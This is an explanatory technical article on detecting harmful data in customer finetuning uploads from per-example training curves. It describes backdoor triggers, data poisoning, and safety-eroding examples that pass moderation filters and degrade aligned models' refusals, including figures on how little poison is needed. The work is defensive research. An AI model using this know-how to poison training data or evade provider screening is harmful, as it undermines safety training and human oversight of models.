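# Detecting harmful data in customer finetuning sets from training dynamics

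## Finetuning services, harmful data and per-example curves

Finetuning means training an already trained language model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Several companies sell it as a service. A customer uploads a file of example prompts and answers, the company trains one of its models on them, and the customer gets a version that does a particular job better, such as writing database queries or answering support tickets in a house style. The original model is usually aligned, meaning its developer has trained it to refuse harmful requests and behave as intended. A customer's data can undo that training, whether or not the customer intends it, so the company has to decide which uploaded examples are safe to train on.

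One proposal is for the provider to record the model's loss (its prediction error), confidence or correctness on each training example at successive points in training. The record for one example is its per-example curve. A dataset's training dynamics are the curves of all its examples and the statistics computed from them. Machine-learning researchers already use such curves to find mislabeled examples. Whether the method also works for harmful data depends on what makes a curve rise or fall.

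### How a finetuning service works

In supervised finetuning, the most common form, each example pairs a prompt with the answer the model should give. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes the usual sequence, in which the customer builds a dataset, uploads it with one example per line, starts a training job on a chosen base model, and tests the result. OpenAI accepts datasets with as few as 10 examples and reports improvements with 50 to 100, while Google Cloud accepts up to 10 million text examples for its Gemini models.

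The provider runs the training on its own machines, and the customer can normally only send prompts to the finished model, although Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026) allow customers of its Tinker service to download the weights of certain open models. Where the weights stay with the provider, an attacker can only upload data and look at outputs. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks, treats this as a separate level of access. In *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025), the provider starts from an aligned model, has no control over the customer's dataset, and must return a model that is still safe. If every uploaded example is harmful, the customer is probably malicious. If less than about 5% are harmful, the customer may have included risky material without knowing it. The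 share in real uploads is probably low.

The provider can see much more of the training than it usually shows customers. Its software must compute the model's loss on each example in order to train on it. Google's customers get only the total loss and the share of correctly predicted tokens (words or pieces of words) at each training step, with no breakdown by example, according to Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*. On Tinker, customers write their own training loop, and each training call returns the model's log-probability for every token, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Loss Functions*. Fireworks AI also offers a forward-only pass, which computes those log-probabilities without changing the model.

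So the raw material for per-example curves already exists, but many finetuning jobs pass over the data only once or a few times, and a single pass yields only one loss per example. To get a curve from such a job, the provider has to stop at intervals and run forward-only passes over the whole dataset. It could run these passes on saved copies of the model. OpenAI, for instance, saves a copy at the end of each epoch (one full pass over the data) and keeps the last three.

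### What providers do now

Providers describe two kinds of checks, one on the text of the data and one on the behavior of the finished model. Microsoft's Azure uses both. According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, Azure automatically screens the data for violence, sexual content, self-harm, and hate and unfairness before training, and the job fails if anything exceeds a set severity. After training, Azure simulates conversations with the new model and blocks deployment if the model gives harmful answers too often. Customers cannot adjust either threshold.

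OpenAI tests the finished model in 13 categories, each with its own pass mark, and blocks the model if too many answers in any category fail. It also rejects some files at the start, under rules that customers find hard to guess. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, an August 2025 thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer had kept only the examples that passed OpenAI's public moderation tool, which was nearly all of them, but the job still failed with an error about an unsafe training file. OpenAI closed finetuning to organizations that had not used it before on May 7, 2026, and from January 6, 2027 even active customers will be unable to start new jobs.

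Other providers publish less detailed rules. For Amazon Bedrock, AWS's *Troubleshooting model customization issues* lists an error for jobs in which automated tests flagged materials as potentially inconsistent with Anthropic's license terms. It advises customers to check their dataset against Anthropic's usage policies. Thinking Machines Lab reserves the right "but not the obligation" to monitor what customers upload. Google's tuning guide describes no screening for harmful content, though Google may well screen without mentioning it there.

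Text screening already blocks some honest customers' finetuning jobs. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, reported that Azure had rejected a job because 70 items were flagged for violence. The organization needed those items to build a classifier, and Microsoft had already given it permission to change the content filters on its deployed models.

### Four kinds of bad data

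A mislabeled example is one whose recorded answer is wrong by accident, such as a billing complaint filed under "technical fault". Training on such examples makes the model worse at its task but seldom makes it dangerous.

An overtly harmful example shows the unwanted behavior in its text, such as a toxic reply or a full answer to a request the model should refuse. A careful reader could spot it, and moderation tools try to do the same.

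Backdoor examples teach the model a behavior that appears only when the input contains a certain feature, the trigger. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so a test of the finished model can easily miss the backdoor. Backdoor examples are a form of poison, data someone deliberately adds to a dataset to change the trained model. Early triggers were odd words or strings. Li and colleagues also list long text templates, topics and cues that cross from one language to another, and suggest thinking of a trigger as a pattern of conditions.

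Safety-eroding examples are the hardest kind of harmful data for a reader to recognize, because their text is harmless but training on them weakens the model's refusals. In *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2025), training on clean examples of shell commands raised one model's rate of harmful answers from 11.7% to 21.3%.

These kinds overlap. A backdoor example may contain an openly toxic answer, and a customer may upload overtly harmful text by mistake, for instance in unfiltered chat logs. It still matters which kind a detector was built for, because detecting wrong labels well is not by itself evidence that it can detect the other kinds.

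### Why reading the text is not enough

Yang and colleagues tested how much harmful data five moderation systems let through. They gave each system the questions from 1,500 question-and-answer pairs labeled harmful in BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. OpenAI's GPT-4o caught the most, flagging 1,108 and missing 392. WildGuard caught 1,075, Llama Guard 2 860, ShieldGemma 771, and OpenAI's moderation tool 602.

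A few standard measures make such results comparable:

- Recall is the share of harmful examples that a detector flags, which for GPT-4o here was about 74%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless examples that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged examples that are in fact harmful.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and is high only when both are.
- AUC, the area under the curve of recall against false positive rate, is the probability that the detector scores a random harmful example above a random harmless one, so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

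Yang and colleagues mixed the 392 missed examples into 77,577 ordinary examples of database queries, where they made up about 0.5% of the data, and finetuned several models on the result. Gemma 2B then gave harmful answers to 46.6% of a set of harmful test questions, against 4.5% after training on the clean data. Llama 2 7B went from zero to 27.6%. Both models wrote database queries as well as before, so a customer checking only the intended task would not have noticed the change. The missed examples seem to have been milder than average, since 500 harmful pairs picked at random took Llama 2 7B to 53.1%, and only 100 took Gemma 2B to 51.1%. Some of the 392 were probably borderline cases.

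Miss rates also depend heavily on the data. *Shape it Up!* tested two guardrail models (smaller models trained to judge whether text is safe) on PureBad, a dataset containing only harmful examples. Granite Guardian 3.1 missed 3% of them and Llama Guard 3 missed 18%. After finetuning, the model scored 79.23% on a standard safety test when Granite Guardian was the filter and 56.35% when Llama Guard was.

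Newer general-purpose models have higher recall, but many also have high false-positive rates. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), nearly all the models tested flagged more than 90% of posts that moderators had acted on. But given one kind of example to guide them, Gemma 3 also flagged 55.1% of randomly chosen posts and Llama 4 flagged 49.2%, while human annotators flagged 2.4%. If the annotators were right, at most about one in 23 of Gemma 3's flags on those random posts was correct. Gemini 3.5 stayed below 6%. Finetuning files may be easier or harder to classify than these social media posts.

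Better readers would help with overtly harmful examples. They help much less when the text shows little sign of harm, which is what a deliberate attacker aims for. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) ran several attack datasets through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flagged nothing in most of them. One dataset mixed 1% adversarial examples into an ordinary collection. The tool flags 10.75% of that ordinary collection, and in the mixed dataset it flagged only ordinary examples.

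### The loss of one answer

The usual starting point for a per-example curve is the loss. Take a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens. The model reads the prompt and the answer so far, and gives a probability to each possible next token. The loss of the answer is the average, over its tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability given to the token that actually comes next:

$$L(x,y) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

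The lower the probability the model gives a token, the more that token adds to the loss, and a token given probability 1 adds nothing. Training software usually leaves the prompt's tokens out of the loss, so a trigger in the prompt affects it only by changing how well the model predicts the answer.

Averaging can hide exactly what a screener is looking for. Suppose an answer has 400 tokens. On 396 of them the loss is 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 61%. The other four carry the harm, perhaps a dangerous quantity or a slur, and the model finds them surprising, with a loss of 5 each (a probability of about 0.7%). The average is

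$$\frac{396 \times 0.5 + 4 \times 5}{400} = 0.545,$$

against 0.5 for an answer with nothing wrong in it. A harmless answer with slightly unusual vocabulary could easily score 0.6. Once the model has learned the four tokens and their loss has dropped to 0.5 as well, the curve has moved by 0.045 in total. In a ten-token answer the same four tokens would have given an average of 2.3, and nobody could miss them.

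Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker sums the token losses instead of averaging them, but this doesn't solve the problem. The harmful answer then has a total loss of 218, compared with 200 for the clean one, but a clean answer of 440 tokens has a total of 220, so differences in length can hide the harmful passage. A provider that wants to catch short harmful passages has to keep the individual token losses, or at least the largest few, though names, numbers and rare words will also stand out.

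The other option is to score safety token by token. *Shape it Up!* does this by giving a guardrail model the answer piece by piece. After each piece the guardrail produces one raw score for "safe" and one for "unsafe", and the method turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1:

$$\text{STAR}^{(t)} = \sigma\left(\text{logit}_{\text{safe}}^{(t)} - \text{logit}_{\text{unsafe}}^{(t)}\right)$$

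Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number into that range. On an answer written to begin with a refusal, turn harmful, and end with another refusal, the score rose, fell sharply and rose again. The provider can train the model to imitate the customer's text where the score is high and keep it close to the original aligned model where the score is low. This deals with the dilution, but the score is still based on reading the text, so a harmful passage that the guardrail fails to detect gets a high score at every token.

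### What a training step on one example does to another

A curve moves because the model trains, and mostly it trains on other examples. Write $\theta$ for the model's parameters, $L_i(\theta)$ for the loss on example $i$, and $g_i$ for the gradient of that loss, the list of numbers that says how fast $L_i$ changes as each parameter changes. In the simplest form of training, a step on example $j$ moves the parameters a small distance against that example's gradient:

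$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\, g_j$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. For a small move, the loss on example $i$ changes by approximately its gradient times the move. Substituting the step gives

$$L_i(\theta') - L_i(\theta) \approx g_i \cdot (\theta' - \theta) = -\eta\, g_i \cdot g_j$$

The inner product $g_i \cdot g_j$ is the gradient alignment of the two examples. Training on $j$ lowers the loss on $i$ if the alignment is positive, raises it if the alignment is negative, and barely changes it if the alignment is near zero. The approximation ignores terms of order $\eta^2$, so it becomes less accurate as the steps get larger. For $i = j$ the change in loss is $-\eta \lVert g_i \rVert^2$, so to this approximation a step on an example never raises that example's own loss.

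Real training averages the gradients of a batch of examples at each step, so the inner products average too. For example, a dataset might have 1,000 examples, all in one batch, with the gradients scaled so that each example's inner product with itself is 1. Of these, 900 belong to one common kind and have an inner product of 0.1 with one another. On the first step, the loss would fall by very different amounts for four sorts of example, with each fall equal to the last column times $\eta/1000$.

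| Example | From itself | From the others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the 900 common examples | 1 | 899 × 0.1 | about 91 |
| An example that contradicts the 900 | 1 | 900 × (−0.1) | −89 |
| A lone example unrelated to the rest | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One of 50 similar examples (0.5 with each other, 0 with the rest) | 1 | 49 × 0.5 | 25.5 |

The model learns the 900 common examples quickly because training on each one also improves its performance on the others. It gets worse at first on the contradicting example, and can improve on it only once it has learned most of the common examples and their gradients have shrunk. The 50 similar examples also reinforce one another, so the model learns them about 25 times as fast as the lone example, which has only its own gradient.

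A curve measures how far an example agrees with the rest of the data and how much of that example the model already knows. Harmful and harmless examples with the same gradients therefore have the same curves. The calculation would not change if the 50 examples were backdoor examples that share a trigger or support tickets in Welsh, or if the lone example were a piece of abuse or a correct answer about a rare disease.

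The part played by existing knowledge is easiest to see for an answer of a single token. The gradient then splits into two factors, and the inner product becomes

$$g_i \cdot g_j = (p_i - y_i)^{\top} J_i J_j^{\top} (p_j - y_j)$$

Here $p_i$ is the model's list of probabilities for the next token, and $y_i$ is a list of the same length with a 1 at the recorded answer and 0 everywhere else. The difference $p_i - y_i$ is the model's remaining error on the example. If the model already gives the recorded answer a probability of 99%, this error is almost zero, so the example's loss hardly changes, and training on the example hardly changes the loss on others. The matrix $J_i$ describes how the model's raw token scores change with each parameter, and the middle factor, $J_i J_j^{\top}$, measures how much the two examples depend on the same parameters in the same way.

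Harmfulness can still affect an example's curve indirectly. An aligned model has been trained against certain answers, so an uploaded example that contains one may start with a high loss and a large gradient. Its curve then reflects the developer's earlier training. A harmful answer that the developer never trained against may not show this pattern. An example that erodes safety may not show it either, because its text may be no harder for the model to predict than ordinary text.

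Commercial finetuning rarely uses the plain step above. The usual optimizer, Adam, keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient and another of its square, and it divides the first by the square root of the second to set the size of the step. Leaving the first average aside, the inner product becomes a weighted one,

$$L_i(\theta') - L_i(\theta) \approx -\eta \sum_k \frac{g_{i,k}\, g_{j,k}}{\sqrt{v_k}}$$

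where $k$ runs over the parameters and $v_k$ is the running average of the squared gradient. Parameters that usually get small gradients count for more than they otherwise would. The running average of the gradient itself means that each step also carries some of the push from earlier batches. An example's loss can therefore rise on the very step that trains on it, and a provider cannot safely attribute a single jump in a curve to the batch that came just before it.

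LoRA (low-rank adaptation) changes which parameters enter the sum. It freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to each chosen weight matrix, expressed as the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 8, the rank Yang and colleagues used, this cuts the number of trainable values from about 16.8 million to 65,536, and only their gradients count. Two examples that would hardly affect each other in full finetuning may affect each other strongly in this smaller space, or the reverse, and the same file can give different curves at a different rank. Google lets customers choose this kind of setting, which it calls adapter size, so it could not assume that a cutoff fitted to curves at one size would hold at another.

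## Mislabeled examples are usually learned late

Large datasets contain wrong labels. A neural network trained for long enough will fit the wrong labels along with the right ones, but it usually fits the right ones first, so for a while the mislabeled examples have higher losses than the others. From about 2018, researchers developed several methods that use this gap, and the proposal to screen finetuning data by its training curves draws on them.

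### Small losses, forgetting and margins

The simplest method is the small-loss rule, which treats the examples with the lowest loss early in training as correctly labeled and ignores the rest. Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, turned it into a training procedure. In epoch $T$, each batch keeps only a share $R(T)$ of its examples, those with the smallest losses:

$$R(T) = 1 - \tau \cdot \min(T/T_k,\ 1)$$

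Here $\tau$ is the noise rate, the share of wrong labels, and $T_k$ is 10. At a noise rate of 45%, the procedure keeps 95.5% of each batch in the first epoch and 55% from the tenth epoch on. A network trained on its own selections would keep repeating its early mistakes, so Co-teaching trains two networks side by side, each on the examples the other selected.

Han and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, after deliberately changing some labels. With half the labels changed at random, ordinary training reached 48.87% accuracy on correctly labeled test photos and Co-teaching reached 74.02%. With 20% changed, the gap was smaller: 76.25% for ordinary training and 82.32% for Co-teaching. These figures measure the finished network's accuracy, which can improve even if the procedure discards many correctly labeled examples.

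The procedure also requires knowing the noise rate. On a set of handwritten digits with 45% of labels wrong, dropping 45% of each batch gave 87.63% accuracy, dropping 56.25% gave 97.89%, and dropping 67.5% gave 69.47%. A finetuning provider doesn't know the share of bad examples in an uploaded file. If it guesses, a rule that drops a fixed share of every file will flag examples even in a clean one.

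Another approach counts how often the network loses an example it had already learned. Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, set $\text{acc}_i^t$ to 1 if the network classifies example $i$ correctly at step $t$ and to 0 otherwise. A forgetting event is a step at which

$$\text{acc}_i^t > \text{acc}_i^{t+1}$$

Toneva and colleagues checked each example only when it came up in a batch, because checking every example after every step would take too much computation. This can miss some of the times the network forgets an example. On CIFAR-10 with its original labels, the network learned 31.3% of the photos and never forgot them in any of five runs. After the researchers changed 20% of the labels, the never-forgotten group contained no mislabeled photos, and the photos the network forgot most often were mislabeled.

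Forgetting counts need long training runs. The ranking of photos by forgetting count became useful after about 25 epochs and settled after about 75. A finetuning job of three epochs with one reading per epoch can show at most one forgetting event per example, so a provider would learn very little from the count.

Averages over the whole curve work better with few readings. *Dataset Cartography* (2020) uses the probability $p_e(y_i \mid x_i)$ that the model gives to the recorded label after each of $E$ epochs, and computes its mean and its standard deviation:

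$$\mu_i = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e(y_i \mid x_i), \qquad \sigma_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\big(p_e(y_i \mid x_i) - \mu_i\big)^2}$$

Plotting the mean against the spread gives a map of the dataset. Easy examples have a high mean and a small spread. Ambiguous examples have a large spread, and they help the model reach high performance. Hard-to-learn examples have a low mean and a small spread, and are often labeling errors. The maps came from RoBERTa-large, a pretrained language model, on four datasets, so this work is closer to finetuning than the photo experiments.

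*Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* (2020) averages a different quantity, the margin. This is the model's raw score $z$ for the recorded label minus its highest raw score for any other label:

$$\text{AUM}_i = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\Big(z_e(y_i) - \max_{c \neq y_i} z_e(c)\Big)$$

The margin is negative whenever the model scores another label above the assigned one. To set a cutoff without knowing the noise rate, the method adds fake examples that behave like mislabeled ones and flags as mislabeled any real example that scores as low. A provider could do the same by pairing some prompts with the answers to other prompts and training a throwaway copy of the model on the resulting data. That cutoff would detect answers that do not fit their prompts, but it could miss harmful answers, many of which do fit.

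All of these formulas assume a short list of possible labels. For a written answer, the nearest equivalent of the label's probability is $e^{-L}$, where $L$ is the average loss per token. The provider also has to decide how low the loss must be before the answer counts as learned.

### Why a wrong label is slow to learn

Gradient alignment explains the delay. Suppose each support ticket in a customer's file has one of two single-token labels, "billing" or "technical fault". The file contains $n$ nearly identical complaints about a bill, all correctly labeled "billing", and one more like them that is mislabeled "technical fault".

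Because the tickets are so similar, the factor $J_i J_j^{\top}$ is about the same for every pair, and for simplicity it can stand as a constant $k$. If the model gives "billing" a probability of $p$ on all these tickets, its remaining error is $(p-1,\ 1-p)$ on a correct ticket and $(p,\ -p)$ on the mislabeled one. The inner products that matter for the mislabeled ticket are then

$$\text{with itself: } 2kp^2, \qquad \text{with each correct ticket: } -2kp(1-p)$$

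The $n$ correct tickets outweigh the mislabeled ticket's gradient as long as $n$ is greater than $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives "billing". At the start, when $p$ is 50%, one correct ticket cancels the mislabeled one. When $p$ reaches 95%, it takes 19. With 900 correct tickets in the file, $p$ would have to reach about 99.9% before the mislabeled ticket's gradient outweighed theirs, and by then the model would give the ticket's recorded label a probability of about 0.1%.

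If the tickets were identical, the model would never learn the wrong label. Real tickets differ in small ways, such as a customer's name or an odd turn of phrase, and the model can eventually tie the wrong label to those details. Because the other tickets don't share the details, training on them does little to weaken that association, but it doesn't strengthen it either. The model has to learn the association from a single example, so it learns it late.

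The argument holds only if mislabeled examples have many similar examples with correct labels, and the mistakes are inconsistent with one another. If a clerk files every refund request under "technical fault", those tickets reinforce one another and the model learns the mistake as though it were a rule.

### A rare example can have the same curve

The table below follows three tickets through five epochs, using made-up numbers. The typical ticket is an ordinary billing complaint with the correct label. The mislabeled ticket is also an ordinary billing complaint, but it is labeled "technical fault". The rare ticket is from a customer whom a software bug charged twice, and it is correctly labeled "technical fault". With only two labels, the margin is $\ln(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is now the probability of the recorded label.

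| | Typical | Mislabeled | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of recorded label, epoch 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Epoch 2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Epoch 3 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Epoch 4 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Epoch 5 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Loss after epoch 2 | 0.11 | 2.30 | 1.90 |
| Learning time (epoch) | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Forgetting events | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean confidence | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
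| Spread of confidence | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Area under the margin | 2.78 | −0.51 | −0.46 |

Every statistic except the forgetting count distinguishes the typical ticket from the other two, but no statistic separates the mislabeled ticket from the rare one by more than a different random seed might. The probability of the correct label for the rare ticket dips in the second epoch because the ticket reads like a billing complaint, so the billing tickets push the model toward the other label. The same effect causes the dip for the mislabeled ticket's assigned label. If a rare ticket were unlike anything else in the file, the probability of its label would rise slowly from its value under the original model, without a dip, and the model would still learn the ticket late.

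Real data show much the same pattern. Among CIFAR-10 photos with their original labels, Toneva and colleagues' network most often forgot unusual or ambiguous ones, such as a truck against a brown background. When they changed a photo's label, the network forgot that photo far more often than before. A wrong label therefore makes a given example harder to learn, but a provider sees each example with only one label and so cannot make that comparison.

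### The rule in finetuned language models

Most of the early experiments trained image networks from scratch, for as many as 200 epochs. A language model has already learned a great deal before finetuning, which may last only three epochs. The best direct evidence on language model losses during finetuning comes from *MANTRA* (Zhao, Fard and Wu, 2025), which finetuned five models of code on two tasks with 5%, 10% or 15% of the training examples corrupted.

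In one task the models wrote summaries of code, and the corrupted summaries were strings of random tokens. With 5% of the summaries corrupted, the older model CodeBERT started with an average loss of 5.36 on corrupted examples and 4.86 on clean ones. By the tenth epoch these losses had fallen to 4.00 and 2.05. CodeT5+, a second small model, had a higher loss on clean examples than on corrupted ones in the first epoch, but a lower one in the second. Three larger models were finetuned with LoRA. At the higher noise rates, CodeLlama's losses formed two distinct groups, but StarCoder2's and Qwen2.5-Coder's did not.

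Random tokens are an easy test because no model can predict them well. Their loss would stay high even if they contradicted nothing else in the data. The other task, sorting code changes by purpose, is a fairer test because its corrupted examples had ordinary labels that were wrong. At 5% and 10% noise, the loss of CodeLlama and StarCoder2 on mislabeled examples rose for a few epochs before it fell, as the ticket calculation predicts. Qwen2.5-Coder's loss on them fell from the first epoch, though it stayed above its loss on clean examples. The training set for this task had only 700 examples.

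Zhao and colleagues also built a filter that fits bell curves to the losses after a few epochs and drops the examples in the high-loss group. With 15% of the summaries corrupted, the filter raised Qwen2.5-Coder's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference text, from 2.66 to 9.51. CodeLlama's score fell slightly, from 11.45 to 11.24. On an uncorrupted file, the filter lowered CodeLlama's score from 14.82 to 12.35, probably because it dropped useful examples, although Qwen2.5-Coder's score rose slightly.

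Yuan, Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Weed Out, Then Harvest*, directly measured how well different methods, including their own detector, Delora, find mislabeled examples. They finetuned Llama 3.1 8B to sort questions by type in the Trec dataset, after changing 20% or 40% of the labels. They report precision and recall for picking out clean examples. The table converts their results for random label changes into the rates at which each method catches mislabeled examples, assuming that exactly 20% or 40% of the labels were wrong.

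| Method | Noise rate | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-loss rule | 20% | 18% | 11% | 28% |
| Small-loss rule | 40% | 13% | 12% | 41% |
| Delora | 20% | 98% | 5% | 84% |

Flagging examples at random would have had a precision of 20% in the first row and 40% in the second, so the small-loss rule did slightly better than chance at the lower noise rate and no better at the higher one. Yuan and colleagues also found that the model fitted clean examples before mislabeled ones, but the rule could not make use of this order.

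The timing of the measurement may be the reason. In *Hide and Seek in Noise Labels*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) plotted the losses of BERT, an older language model, on the same dataset with 40% of labels wrong. Early in training, the mislabeled examples had clearly higher losses. As the model memorized them, the two loss distributions moved closer together, so a cutoff that worked in an early epoch failed in a later one. A provider that measures loss only at the end of each epoch could miss the period when mislabeled examples are easy to separate.

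Delora gets around this by training two LoRA adapters on the same data. The early adapter can change freely at first but less and less as training goes on, while the late adapter is restricted at first and then released. If the late adapter fits an example better than the early one, Delora flags the example. Besides timing, the detector also learns from examples whose labels GPT-4o confirmed and others whose labels Yuan, Chen and Zhang deliberately flipped. At 20% noise, removing that training lowered the final classifier's accuracy from 98.46% to 96.91%, and removing the limits on the adapters lowered it to 96.46%, so the two seem to matter about equally. All the tests were on classification.

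Steele (2026), in *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise*, offers a theory of why LoRA models fit clean examples first. Correctly labeled examples have gradients that point in shared directions, while randomly mislabeled examples each pull in a direction of their own. Under simplifying assumptions, including that the model stays close to where it started, the model begins to memorize wrong labels at around

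$$t^* \sim \frac{1}{\gamma \sigma_r}\ln\frac{1}{\eta}$$

where $\gamma$ is the learning rate, $\sigma_r$ is the strength of the weakest shared direction that the adapter can represent, and $\eta$ is the noise rate. The rarer the mistakes, the later the model learns them. Going from 30% of labels wrong to 0.5% multiplies the logarithm by about 4.4, so a short finetuning job might end before the model has memorized any of them.

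Steele also proves that a LoRA adapter of rank $r$ on a $d$ by $k$ matrix cannot fit every possible set of labels once there are more than $r(d+k-r)$ examples. That limit probably matters little to a finetuning service, because many customers upload a few hundred or a few thousand examples. The limit for one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 8 is 65,472 examples, and a large model usually has dozens of adapted matrices.

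In Steele's experiments with DistilBERT, a small language model, the loss on clean news articles fell first, while the loss on mislabeled ones leveled off before falling. A detector that compared a rank-4 adapter with a rank-16 one reached an F1 of 91.1% on news topics with 30% of labels wrong, and 79.6% on film reviews. Single runs with 20% and 40% of the news labels wrong reached F1 scores of 78.7% and 82.2%. Steele tested only random label changes, which best fit the assumption that each mislabeled example pushes the model's weights in a different direction.

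*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) measured models only after training, but its results help separate the effects of wrong labels from those of untidy text. Finetuning on reviews with 40% of the sentiment labels flipped reduced Qwen2 0.5B's accuracy from 94.41% to 57.72%, and Llama 2 7B's from 94.12% to 85.13%. Adding typing errors to 40% of the reviews barely changed either model's accuracy. The smaller model had evidently learned many of the wrong labels by the end of training, so a provider that looked only at final losses might find few signs of them.

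These results support the rule that language models learn mislabeled examples late in finetuning, at least on average over many examples. They give much less support to using a fixed loss cutoff to detect them.

### Wrong labels learned first

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found the opposite order in a small two-layer network trained from random weights. The network learned to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. They trained it on half of all possible sums, after replacing some of the answers with random wrong ones. With several optimizers, the network's accuracy on the wrong answers rose earlier than its accuracy on the right ones, and the gap was larger when fewer answers were wrong.

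Liu and Lu explain this by the size of the groups. The network trained on the full batch, so every step used the whole dataset. At the start, the combined gradients of the right and wrong answers partly opposed each other, but each step still lowered the loss of both groups. There were fewer wrong answers, and their loss fell more per example. They expect the effect to weaken or disappear with small batches, because each step would contain different wrong answers.

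The task probably matters too. Two similar support tickets usually have the same label, but 3 + 5 and 3 + 6 have different answers, and learning one doesn't help the network predict the other until it has learned the rule for addition. Until then, similar examples don't make a correct sum any easier to learn than a wrong one. A pretrained language model has already learned many such rules before finetuning.

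Liu and Lu also report a check on handwritten digits, again with full-batch training. With 5% of labels wrong, accuracy against the given labels after the first epoch was 10.87% on mislabeled images and 2.86% on clean ones. After the second epoch, it was 6.47% on mislabeled images and 46.29% on clean ones. The first-epoch result is weak evidence of early memorization, because the network could have scored 10.87% without memorizing anything. A network that gets only 2.86% of digits right gives a wrong digit for the other 97.14%. A randomly chosen wrong label would match that digit in about one ninth of those cases, which is 10.8% of all mislabeled images.

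Ordinary finetuning differs from the arithmetic experiment because it uses small batches, a pretrained model and different tasks. The smallest jobs are a partial exception, since a file with 10 examples can fit into one batch, which makes every step a full-batch step.

### Harmful answers need not contradict their neighbors

The argument for late learning depends on mislabeled examples contradicting similar examples in the dataset, but a harmful example often has no similar examples to contradict. For example, a file of database queries might also contain a request for instructions on making a poison, with a fluent and accurate reply. The queries don't teach the model how to answer that request, so the gradient alignment between them and the harmful example may be close to zero. It may even be positive, since both kinds of example teach the model to do what the user asks.

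A harmful reply, unlike a wrong label, follows from its prompt. Its grammar is good and its facts may be correct, so a capable model can predict most of its tokens from the start. In contrast, the random strings kept CodeBERT's loss near 4 for ten epochs.

An aligned model may start with a high loss on a harmful reply because of its refusal training. But the customer's file doesn't contain the refusal examples, so nothing in it raises the loss again after the model first trains on the reply, and training on a few similar harmful examples would lower the loss on all of them. The loss could therefore start high and fall quickly, whereas the loss on a mislabeled example stays high for several epochs.

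A provider can't use these methods to determine which side of a disagreement is harmful. Suppose a file made up almost entirely of harmful answers also contained one proper refusal. The other examples would push up the refusal's loss, just as the billing complaints pushed up the loss on the misfiled ticket, and a detector built to find wrong labels would flag the refusal.

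## Backdoor examples are often learned early

The loss on backdoor examples often falls before the loss on clean data. To make a model respond to a trigger, an attacker puts the same trigger and the same kind of answer into many examples, and each of them teaches the model the same connection. A mislabeled example also contradicts its neighbors, but it is slow to learn because nothing else in the dataset supports it. A provider that kept only the low-loss examples, as Co-teaching does, would therefore keep the backdoor examples and discard some of the customer's good data.

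### How a shared trigger speeds up learning

We can use the support tickets to work out how strong the trigger has to be. Suppose a file contains $n$ billing complaints correctly labeled "billing" and $m$ similar complaints that all contain the same odd phrase and that an attacker has labeled "technical fault". Two ordinary tickets overlap by $k$, as before. Two tickets that both contain the phrase overlap by $k + t$, where $t$ is what the phrase adds.

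At the start, when the model gives each label 50%, the inner product is $(k+t)/2$ for two poisoned tickets, $k/2$ for two clean ones and $-k/2$ for one of each. Summed over the whole file, the first step lowers the losses in proportion to

$$\text{poisoned: } m(k+t) - nk, \qquad \text{clean: } (n-m)k$$

so the loss on the poisoned tickets falls faster whenever

$$\frac{t}{k} > \frac{2(n-m)}{m}$$

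In a file of 1,000 tickets with 200 poisoned, the phrase has to add more than 6 times the overlap of two ordinary tickets. With 100 poisoned it has to add more than 16 times, and with 10 poisoned more than 196 times. Examples in a varied dataset overlap much less than near-identical complaints, so $k$ is smaller and the condition is easier to meet. Still, the calculation suggests that the model learns poison early when the trigger is conspicuous and the share of poison is large, and that it may learn a faint or rare trigger later than the clean data. The calculation also assumes that clean examples only work against the backdoor, but *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) found that they can strengthen it.

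*Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization* (Wang, Wang et al., 2024) describes a backdoor as the memorization of one element of a text, such as a word, phrase, sentence structure or style. It proves an upper bound on the model's error on new inputs containing the trigger, and this bound falls as the share of training examples with that element rises. Some attacks use a different trigger for every input, but the paper reports that these seldom succeed unless the attacker also controls the training, which a finetuning customer usually doesn't.

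### Anti-Backdoor Learning

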